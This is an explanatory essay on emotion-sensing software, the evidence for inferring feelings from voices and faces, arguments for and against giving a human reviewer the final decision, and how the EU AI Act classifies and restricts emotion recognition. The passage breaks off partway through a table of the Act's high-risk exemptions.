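# Human oversight of emotion-sensing systems and who makes the final decision

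## What emotion-sensing systems report and where the decision begins

An emotion-sensing system is software that infers what a person feels or intends from their face, voice, body, physiology or written words. Its output, called a reading, is a label such as "angry" or a score such as 0.72 for distress. *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health* (Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues, 2025) dates work on speech to the 1990s, when it was proposed for human-machine interaction. That work has since moved into medicine. Of the 14 clinical studies the paper reviews, eight dealt with depression and other mood disorders, three with suicide risk and three with psychotic disorders. Software that reads faces is also sold outside medicine, for instance to market researchers who want to predict whether an advertisement will work.

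A use of emotion sensing is consequential when the system's reading can change what happens to the person, such as whether they are treated, questioned, hired or visited by police. A wrong reading of an advertisement's audience matters little by comparison. Many laws and guidelines require a human to make the final decision in consequential uses, meaning the last choice before something happens to or for the person. The requirement's effectiveness depends partly on what the system and its designers have already determined before the human reviews the case.

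### From a signal to an action

Suppose a health service runs a phone advice line. A caller answers a recorded question about why they are calling, then waits for a nurse. Meanwhile, software scores the caller's voice for acute distress from 0 to 1 and moves callers who score at or above a chosen threshold to the front of the queue. The nurse who picks up sees the score and decides whether to give advice, arrange an appointment or send an ambulance.

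The line is invented but plausible. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) describes two earlier studies that sorted callers into low and high risk from the sound of the call, one of them on an Australian telehealth service. In *TRIDENT*, Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025) propose a system for Caribbean emergency lines in which vocal distress helps to set the order in which dispatchers take calls, but they have not yet validated it on real emergency calls.

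The process starts with a recording, from which the software computes features, physical quantities such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate, pauses and the spread of energy across frequencies. Some features describe a few milliseconds of sound and others a whole phrase. One standard set contains 62 features, according to *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024), a review of nearly three decades of research on emotion in the voice.

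A model then turns the features into a reading. Developers train it on labeled recordings, so it gives a new recording the label that similar ones had. Some models choose among categories such as happy, sad and angry. Others rate the voice on scales, most often valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited).

Facial software must first find a face in the picture, then score it for each emotion category. Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers (2021), in *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, tested three commercial products and used the highest-scoring category as the label. They describe the scores both as estimates of intensity and as probabilities, and this ambiguity matters to anyone who has to act on them. A score of 0.72 for distress could mean that the caller is quite distressed or probably distressed. Only the second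 is a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely its reading is to be right.

Sometimes the software produces no reading. The three products failed on fewer than 1% of faces in laboratory photographs. On 1,387 film stills, with their odd angles and poor light, the failure rates were 0.5%, 20.3% and 74.2%. For the third product, the researchers also discarded images below a quality limit. Somebody has to decide what happens to people whom the software cannot score. On the phone line, a caller with a bad connection keeps the same place in the queue unless the designers have provided otherwise. In their design, Galbraith and colleagues move a call up when the voice is distressed and the software cannot transcribe the speech reliably, because they expect callers under stress to slip into the creole varieties that transcription software handles worst.

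### What the cut-off decides

The last step before action is a threshold, or cut-off, which turns a continuous score into an alert. To see what depends on it, suppose the phone line has 1,000 callers in a day and 20 of them are in acute distress. The base rate, meaning the share of all the people examined who really are in the state in question, is then 2%.

| | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
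| Callers in acute distress who move to the front | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Callers in acute distress who stay in the ordinary queue | 4 | 10 |
| Other callers who move to the front | 98 of 980 | 20 of 980 |
| Share of the moved callers who are in acute distress | 14% | 33% |

Both columns use the same software, callers and scores. At the lower cut-off, the system detects 80% of the people who are really in the state (its sensitivity) and raises 98 false alarms, which are alerts about people who are not in that state. The higher cut-off removes most of the false alarms but misses six more people who needed help quickly. Which cut-off is better can't be determined from the audio. It depends on how much a delay harms a distressed caller and how much it harms the callers who wait longer because of false alarms.

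Whoever sets the alert threshold has therefore made part of the decision, perhaps months before the call. The nurse is a reviewer, a human who sees the reading and can accept, change or reject it. She can override the reading, which means deciding against what it recommends, for example by giving ordinary advice to a caller who has a high score but sounds fine. But she overrides one call at a time, after the queue has put that call first. She receives no alert for the ten distressed callers who scored below 0.8, so she has nothing to reject. Even at the stricter setting, two in three alerts are false. If she treats those callers as urgent because of the score, despite what she can hear, she shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

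Designers make other choices besides the threshold. Galbraith and colleagues add a second score for what the caller says, because trained responders and composed bystanders may report a life-threatening emergency in a level voice, and a caller can sound equally frantic about a burning house and lost keys. In their examples, a pothole earns 10 points, a spreading house fire 50, and children trapped in a fire 80. They chose the weights behind these points and write that local emergency services should adjust them to their own priorities. They also insist that triage stays with trained dispatchers, who do make the medical judgements in this design, but the software sets the order in which calls reach them.

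### Why a reading is an inference

Some parts of an emotion-sensing system do take measurements. In recordings of life-threatening emergencies, which Galbraith and colleagues cite from earlier work, speakers' average pitch rose from 123.9 to 200.1 hertz. Anyone with the recordings can check those numbers. "Distress" is a conclusion about why the pitch rose, and loud surroundings or excitement might raise it too. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), which documents an art installation about face-reading software, describes this step as "a physical measurement, renamed as an emotion".

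Researchers have disputed for decades how safely emotion can be inferred from outward signs, mostly facial expressions. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued from cross-cultural research that a few basic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) each have a facial expression that people everywhere recognise. Many commercial systems still use his categories. In 2019 Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues tested this view against the evidence in a long review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They distinguished two conditions the view must meet. For anger, scowling must be reliable, meaning that angry people usually scowl, and specific, meaning that people who are not angry usually don't. Software that infers anger from a scowl depends heavily on specificity.

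Reliability was weak. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 participants that the review cites, the expected facial configuration appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes on average, which is more than chance for most emotions but too little to rely on. The reviewers could say less about specificity because most studies did not report how often the face appeared without the feeling. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, eight produced the smile that researchers associate with genuine happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with other people. The wide-eyed gasp that Western subjects call fear looks like a threat to Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl alone, though they did not conclude that faces carry no information.

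Recent assessments have not overturned this. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, accept that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance, but call the relationship "weak and variable". Lee, Hwang and Kim (2026), in *From seeing to showing*, write that whether faces reliably mirror feelings "remains highly contested". They point to display rules, which are learned norms about which feelings people may show and where. They also point to suppression, in which people who hold back an expression go on feeling much the same while their bodily arousal rises. A caller who has learned not to make a fuss could be holding back in this way.

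Some evidence does support a link between facial expressions and emotions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. But a real pattern across tens of thousands of videos can still leave considerable doubt about any single face. The link also does not hold for every feeling. *More than just smiling* (2026) found no specific facial configuration for five positive emotions, including awe and admiration. Researchers disagree about how strong and how general the link is, and a system that judges one person at one moment needs it to be strong.

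The same is largely true of voices. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues tried to describe how each emotion sounds and concluded, with some disappointment, that this could not be done from the existing literature. Studies contradict one another, and the match between sound and emotion varies with the speaker's language and culture.

### Where the "correct" answers come from

A model learns from labeled examples, and its developers judge it by how often it reproduces labels of the same sort, so the meaning of a reading depends on who supplied the labels. Emotion recognition has no gold standard comparable to the right answer in speaker identification, as *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) notes, so developers mostly get their labels from the perceptions of hired raters, or from actors.

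In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) examined an Italian speech collection that records both the emotion each speaker was assigned and the emotion listeners heard. Its 431 speakers acted six emotions and a neutral state in 6,902 clips, and five listeners judged every clip. The listeners' most common answer matched the assigned emotion in 79.1% of clips, while a single listener's answer matched it 66.4% of the time. Listeners recognized fear least often. Because a conventional model needs one label per clip, the researchers broke ties by choosing whichever tied category came first in their list. They acknowledge that this rule makes the experiment repeatable but does not strengthen the consensus. A developer who used these labels without the vote counts could not tell a unanimous "fear" from one chosen by the tie-breaking rule.

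Neither the actor's instructions nor the listeners' votes record what anyone felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared observers' ratings of unacted monologues with the speakers' ratings of their own state, made just afterwards. On a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, agreement between speakers and observers was 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for activation. A voice model trained on observers' ratings of podcasts agreed moderately with observers about how activated the monologue speakers were (0.48) but hardly at all with the speakers themselves (0.03). This is a problem for the phone line because the sound of a voice mainly conveys activation, so a distress score from sound alone probably depends on it.

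More hopefully, the same study found that predictions of valence from the words reached 0.8 when a language model rated the content as very important to the speaker personally. Callers in a crisis may well belong in that group. The researchers did not repeat the analysis for activation, which they considered too unreliable. Readers also don't always see the same emotions in a text as its writer. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found that people who wrote customer-service messages and the outsiders who labelled them agreed only slightly about the emotions in them, at about 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

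The choice of example faces can also make a system seem more accurate than it is. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) points out that developers of face-reading models typically fine-tune a neural network on pictures that each show one basic emotion, so the model learns extreme, textbook expressions that seldom occur in life. Testing often has the same weakness. In *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026) sought evidence for using such software in health care by testing it on positive, negative and neutral faces that healthy participants posed. Dawel and colleagues object to using posed faces in general. A posed face has no feeling behind it, so a test with posed faces can show whether viewers agree about an expression but not whether they have correctly identified a feeling.

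Even data from real situations is selected before a model is trained on it. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* used real calls, and two trained raters reassessed each caller's risk. The researchers then excluded every caller whose level of risk was ambiguous. This produces clean labels but leaves the model with no examples of the callers about whom a nurse would most want a second opinion. Models can also amplify slight errors in their labels. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a network trained on the answers of people who were slightly biased towards seeing faces as sad became much more biased than they were.

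### Lie detection

Detecting lies means determining whether a person believes what he is saying, which is a separate task from recognizing his emotional state. A frightened witness, for example, may well be truthful. Security work mixes the two tasks. Barrett and colleagues report that FBI and US Transportation Security Administration agents learned to look for emotions "and other intentions" in standard facial configurations to catch terrorists.

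Experiments on lie detection are relevant to human review of emotion readings because in both cases the reviewer receives a machine's inference about something hidden in another person's mind and has only weak outward signs to check it against. Lies are also easier to study, because an experimenter can know who lied and can therefore count how often an override corrected the machine and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers studying feelings usually have no better check than the person's own report.

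Such results apply better to how people treat a machine's verdict than to how accurate emotion readings are, and even then with some caution. People who judge statements tend to assume that others are telling the truth (truth bias), so they lean towards one answer before they see any reading. A nurse who listens for distress may lean the other way, because the mistake she has most reason to fear is sending a caller in danger back to the queue.

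## Reasons for giving a person the final decision

China, the United States, the European Union, the African Union and several other governments have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important algorithmic decisions, according to *The right to human decision*. But in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq observed that no jurisdiction had clearly justified it. Supporters give four main reasons for the right, and each requires something different of the reviewer. A person can catch the machine's errors, can listen, and can answer for what happens, and the people whom the machine reads know things about themselves that no observer does.

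### Correcting errors

The error-correction argument has three premises. The first is that an emotion-sensing system works from a narrow signal, such as the sound of a voice. The second is that a reviewer knows, or can find out, things the signal leaves out. On the advice line, for instance, the nurse might learn that a breathless caller has just run upstairs. The third is that reviewers use this knowledge well enough that their overrides prevent more harm than they cause. The conclusion is that a reviewer should check each reading and be free to reject it.

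It is widely accepted that sensors miss things, but the premise that overrides do more good than harm is doubtful. At the stricter cut-off in the advice-line example, 30 callers a day move to the front of the queue, and only ten of them are in acute distress. Suppose the nurse rightly treats 12 of the 20 false alarms as ordinary calls, but wrongly does the same with two of the distressed callers. Her overrides cut the number of mistakes among these 30 people from 20 to ten, but they still do more harm than good if failing a distressed caller is more than six times as bad as giving someone an urgent response they didn't need.

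*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) discusses a similar check at borders, where police officers review an AI system's analysis of passenger records before deciding whether to investigate a traveller. One official reason for the review is that officers can offset the system's bias. The paper lists three ways the review can fail: officers may rely too heavily on the output, have too little time, or not know enough to challenge it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi still think the extra safeguard is preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

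Huq is more critical, because human judges are biased too. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. He also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. The probation studies are the better evidence, because a criminal sentence has no correct answer to compare it with, and Huq concedes that disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement flawed.

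Huq's case against the error-correction argument also assumes that the machine usually predicts better than a person would, which nobody can take for granted with emotion sensing. He rules out machine decisions where there is no sound way to define or measure the outcome, and raises this objection to tools that claim to predict violence. Developers who take their "correct" emotions from actors and hired listeners have a similar problem. This is a good reason to distrust the software's reading, but it doesn't make a human reviewer more accurate. Someone who watches the same video clip as the software has the same weak evidence, whereas a nurse who can ask a question can get more.

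In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that people's flaws don't imply that machines would decide better, partly because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which error rates don't measure.

### Being heard

A decision can be accurate and still treat someone badly. The argument from respect is that people whose treatment depends on a judgement about them should be able to respond to it and hear the reasons for it. Responding is worthwhile only if the decider can take into account facts that nobody planned for. A human should make the final decision because humans can do this and software can't.

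Corrêa and colleagues illustrate the point with a teacher whose student keeps failing. By talking to the student, the teacher learns of a learning disability, or of younger siblings who need care at home, and can extend a deadline or arrange support. Huq begins with a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

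Huq accepts that Taylor's case is troubling but doubts that it supports a general right. If everyone who loses can appeal to a human, those who do will tend to have money, education or confidence, and some will have no good case. The official can't easily tell an honest appellant from a dishonest one, so the appeals will produce new errors as well as corrections. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, a new reason can't change the outcome. Public bodies also make many decisions, including street stops and a court's refusal to hear an appeal, without giving reasons.

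Huq also questions the link between human decision-makers and dignity. An overworked official who judges a welfare claimant in a few minutes may humiliate her more than a machine would. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, have found it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. He thinks the wish for a human to decide may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share.

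Some of these objections are weaker when applied to emotion sensing. No statute lists the facts that make a caller distressed, so an unexpected explanation can always matter. The objection about humiliation is stronger, since a person may well prefer an impersonal questionnaire to a stranger's opinion of her state of mind. But a questionnaire at least lets her describe that state herself, which software that listens to her voice does not.

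Respect for a person could require taking care over a decision, even if the decision would be correct without it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that nobody may presume that a general pattern fits a particular person. Before making a decision that could harm someone, the decider must take enough care to be confident that the person is not an exception, and a greater risk of harm requires more confidence. A decider who doesn't take this care violates the right even if the decision happens to be correct. On this view, a nurse who sends police to a caller's home based on a score, without talking to him, has wronged him even if he turns out to be in danger. However, the paper places this duty on machines as well as on the people who use them, so it supports making decisions carefully more directly than it supports having humans make them.

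Respect requires a person who listens before deciding and can act on what they hear, so a human signature is not enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would sign the ruling or revise it. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, and the state agency would investigate each case in which the referee disagreed with the software. The claimant would receive reasons signed by a person, but those reasons would come from the software, and the referee would have little time to think of others and some incentive to accept the software's.

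### Answering for the outcome

When a decision harms someone, somebody should have to explain it and make amends, and should have reason to be more careful next time. Software can't do these things. Corrêa and colleagues note that the law uses liability to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and that so far only humans can pay compensation or fear the consequences. Whoever makes the final decision is the obvious person to answer for it, so on this argument a human should make it.

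That someone must answer for a harm does not mean the reviewer must, because blaming a person is fair only if they had enough control to prevent it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

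Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps and made the accident much worse, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

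Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots had flown mostly in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor automatic systems. They let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots. One typical story did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

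Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months studying the causes and had found the manufacturer at fault. The technician also had no way to detect the problem, apart from patients' reports of pain. Elish's comparison suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. She studied how Americans assign blame and leaves open how courts would assign liability.

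*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who gets the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. A reviewer of emotion readings could easily be in the same position. The advice line's records would show that a nurse gave ordinary advice to a caller with a score of 0.85, but they might omit who set the cut-off, who decided how many nurses to employ, and the fact that two in three alerts are false.

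After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two of them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, agrees that the investigation could have been more thorough. But he holds the chief and the companies more responsible, since they chose to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

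Philosophers have tried to say what kind of control a person needs to be fairly held responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from weapons that select their own targets, but intend their account to apply more widely. They argue that a person who is present and can press a button doesn't necessarily have control, because that person may be able to affect only a minor part of the process, may have too little information, or may not understand what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

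The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, and would have to respond differently if these were different. They give the example of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave right answers by tracking the wrong property. A distress detector would do the same if it responded to bad phone lines because most of the distressed callers in its training data happened to have them.

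The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one human, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who properly understands the system. This person need not be the last to act. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, responsibility for a missed caller might trace back to the manager who approved the cut-off months earlier.

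People can have meaningful control of a system in this sense and still use it for bad ends. Meaningful control also doesn't require a reviewer to approve every output. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests human control over a drone swarm's purpose, limits and morally significant classifications, but not over every movement. Following Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, it also distinguishes gaps in responsibility that a signature can hide. A reviewer's name on a form gives the public someone to blame, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can explain why the system produced the reading or that anyone could have prevented the harm.

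### The person's own account

Both the machine and the reviewer compared so far are observers, and people usually know what they feel better than an observer does. Anyone who takes consequential action based on a claim about someone's feelings should consult the best available evidence. People should therefore have a chance to correct a reading of their feelings before anyone acts on it.

Experiments cannot easily prove that people know their own feelings best, because researchers generally use people's own reports as the standard. El-Tawil and colleagues' comparison of monologues, for example, showed that speakers and observers disagreed about how the speakers felt, but not that the speakers were right. The claim rests instead on the ordinary facts that a person has the feeling, often knows what caused it, and knows how she normally looks and sounds.

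People do not always describe their own feelings accurately. A young child may not have the words, and someone in a psychotic episode may describe his state poorly. Others have reason to mislead. A suspect may hide his fear, and a caller in danger may insist that she is fine so that no one stops her. Even people who know what they feel may not know what should happen next. A nurse, for example, can judge better than a frightened caller whether the caller's chest pain needs an ambulance.

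One argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, though this supports giving a reviewer the final decision only indirectly. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes writing on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the people affected by a decision can understand, question and reshape it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the legal principle that people should have a fair hearing.

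People need a say in a decision before it can harm them. Green points out that a right to request review leaves people to seek a remedy after the harm has happened, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The advice line could ask callers directly whether they need immediate help, before the software ranks them. The person's authority also depends on a human official, though one whose main job is to take the person's account seriously. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which an organization explains its decisions but gives nobody a real capacity to check or contest them.

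### Requirements that reviewers may be unable to meet

Green examined 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen emphasize that a human must have discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which seems to mean that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all other relevant information.

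Green argues that none of these approaches works. An organization can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and most of the research he reviews finds that they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Explanations of the algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He sees a basic mismatch when agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

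The evidence is mixed. One evaluation he cites found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and he says whether better designs could help is an open question. The mismatch he describes also may not apply to emotion sensing. A health service might buy such software to save time, without proof that it detects distress better than nurses do. The software's mistakes would then be easier to catch, but the service would have less reason to use it.

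Green's second criticism is that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court's concern about fairness still applies. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by describing it as only a second opinion. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares such uses of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, since the phrase reassures people without evidence that the human has any effect.

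If Green is right that reviewers correct few errors, or add as many as they remove, the error-correction argument fails. The argument from respect can survive, since a reviewer can listen honestly to someone and still misjudge him, although a reviewer who consistently disbelieves one group isn't listening in the sense the argument requires. Somebody must still answer for the outcome, but it would be unfair to blame a reviewer who had no realistic chance of preventing it, so responsibility moves to the people who bought and configured the system. The case for asking the person being assessed becomes stronger, because it doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill at reading emotions.

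### Keep the reviewer, ban the system or justify it first

Someone who accepts the argument from respect can reasonably want a person to make the final decision even if that doesn't improve accuracy. The nurse can hear an explanation, change course and tell the caller why. This position is strongest when the reviewer talks with the person being assessed and has the time and authority to depart from the score. It is weak when the reviewer processes readings of people she never meets.

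Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, based on sound data, built to professional standards, and subject to audits that improve it for everybody. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets his proposal as a call for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. For emotion sensing, it is again difficult to decide what to calibrate against, since an audit that compared a system's readings with listeners' labels would not test whether those readings match what people feel.

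The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, wants governments to ban emotion recognition in all contexts. It made this case to the Dutch data protection authority in *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), about the EU's ban on such systems in workplaces and schools. EPIC argues that the systems don't work and discriminate, for instance by reading Black people's faces as angrier than white people's when the expressions are identical. It describes an "aggression detector" in US schools, which its makers had trained in a Dutch pub district and which reacted to cheering, loud laughter and coughing.

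EPIC also argues that much of the harm would remain even if the systems worked perfectly, because constant monitoring discourages people from expressing themselves and creates distrust between students and teachers. It adds that schools could respond to distress in less intrusive ways, such as with more counselling. A reviewer can't remove this harm, because it occurs before anyone sees a reading. Green similarly argues that in facial recognition and predictive policing, even ideal reviewers would only make an unjust practice harder to oppose.

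The case for a total ban is less complete. EPIC concludes that the technology doesn't work, while Barrett and colleagues found that facial expressions are unreliable but carry some information. The only settings EPIC discusses in detail are schools and workplaces, where people can hardly refuse. A patient who freely agrees to let software monitor his voice for signs of relapse is in a different situation. Anyone who wants the ban to cover him has to show that his consent isn't meaningful, that the readings are too poor to help him, or that permitted uses will spread to people who haven't agreed.

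Green proposes moving oversight from the individual reviewer to institutions before a system goes into use. An agency would first have to justify the system in writing. It would ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the system becomes. If not, it would consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Where a decision needs much judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In most other cases, the agency would need evidence that the algorithm and its reviewers decide better together, first from experiments with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring overrides.

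The public, or a body accountable to it, would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that since 2018 has required city departments to get City Council approval before using surveillance technology. A ban like EPIC's would set a limit that agencies could not cross. A service like the advice line could go ahead if tests showed that nurses who see the score handle calls better than nurses who don't.

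This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, and makes it harder for them to blame a nurse later. But Green designed it for government agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a private employer or clinic unless lawmakers extended it. He also admits that strong public participation in such decisions remains an unsolved problem. Approval in advance is also of little use to a caller whom the software later misreads, because she still needs somebody who will listen to her and has the power to change the decision.

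## When the law requires a human decision-maker

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI systems, has detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Whether the nurse on the advice line must be able to overrule the software depends on three questions, asked in order: whether the software recognizes emotions in the legal sense, whether the Act bans this use of it, and, if not, whether the system is high-risk. The answers determine the duties of the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, and of the deployer, the organization that uses it (here, the health service).

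In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the oversight duties for emotion recognition to 2 December 2027 without changing their wording.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, gives the most detailed account of which systems are high-risk. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. Even the final version will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading.

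### What the Act counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that software extracts from physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as a face, a gait, a heartbeat, a voice or a typing rhythm. EU data protection law limits the term to data that allow or confirm someone's identification. The AI Act has no such limit, so the advice line's software can qualify even if it isn't built to identify callers.

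The European Commission counts software that infers emotion from the way someone types as emotion recognition, but not software that analyzes the content or style of a text. A program that scored only the transcript of a call would therefore probably fall outside the definition, even if it gave the caller the same distress score as one that analyzed their voice.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, so a car system that monitors the driver's eyes for drowsiness isn't an emotion recognition system. Software that only detects an obvious expression isn't one either. The Commission's example is a broadcaster's device that counts how often its presenters smile. If the device used the smiles to infer that a presenter was happy, it would qualify as an emotion recognition system. On the advice line, "raised voice" would be an expression and "distressed" would be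 an inferred emotion.

Providers have an incentive to describe their products in terms that avoid the definition. The Commission rules out one way of doing this by treating a system that detects an "angry attitude" the same as one that detects anger. The boundary between emotions and physical states will be harder to enforce. One product might classify a slow, flat voice as fatigue, while another classifies the same voice as low mood.

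The Act's definition does not depend on how much a reading matters to the person. The Commission's examples include police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture", ceiling cameras that help a concert venue send guards to an angry part of the crowd, a test of players' reactions to a video game, and a watch that tells its wearer about his own mood. The category therefore includes some inconsequential uses, while excluding consequential ones that work from text.

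### Banned uses

The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions among nine practices the Act prohibits. The ban took effect in February 2025. It has an exception for medical or safety reasons but none for human review, so an employer can't make such a system lawful by having a manager check each reading of a worker's mood. The Commission's guidelines from February 2025 also apply the ban to job applicants.

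The health service would be breaking the law if the advice line's software scored the nurses' voices for irritation. The ban does not cover scoring the callers, because they are neither the service's workers nor its students. A system allowed under the medical or safety exception is still high-risk, so its users need the oversight described below.

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the privacy research organization Future of Privacy Forum, found that no authority had announced any enforcement action in the first year. The forum also describes enforcement powers as scattered among many national authorities.

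### When a permitted use is high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, with emotion recognition at point 1(c). In one of the European Commission's examples, a call centre analyzes customers' voices, partly to work out when to pass an angry customer to a human agent. The advice line's software does much the same with distressed callers. It might also be high-risk under point 5(d), which covers evaluating emergency calls.

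According to the Commission, a provider can't avoid high-risk status by having a nurse always make the final decision. Classification depends on what the system is for, and a human reviewer doesn't change that. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, so it can't exempt a system from that status.

Under an exemption in Article 6(3), however, a provider may treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. These are meant to identify systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Human involvement can help to show that a condition applies, for instance because a person had already finished the work that the software checks. The table gives the Commission's main examples and limits.

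| Condition | Example that could qualify | What would disqualify a system |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the material, or labeling it as more or less useful |
| Improves a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Producing a substantially different result |
| Detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them | Checking officials' completed eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | Replacing or influencing the completed assessment without proper human review |
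| Performs a preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a case | Evaluating the specific case or recommending an outcome |

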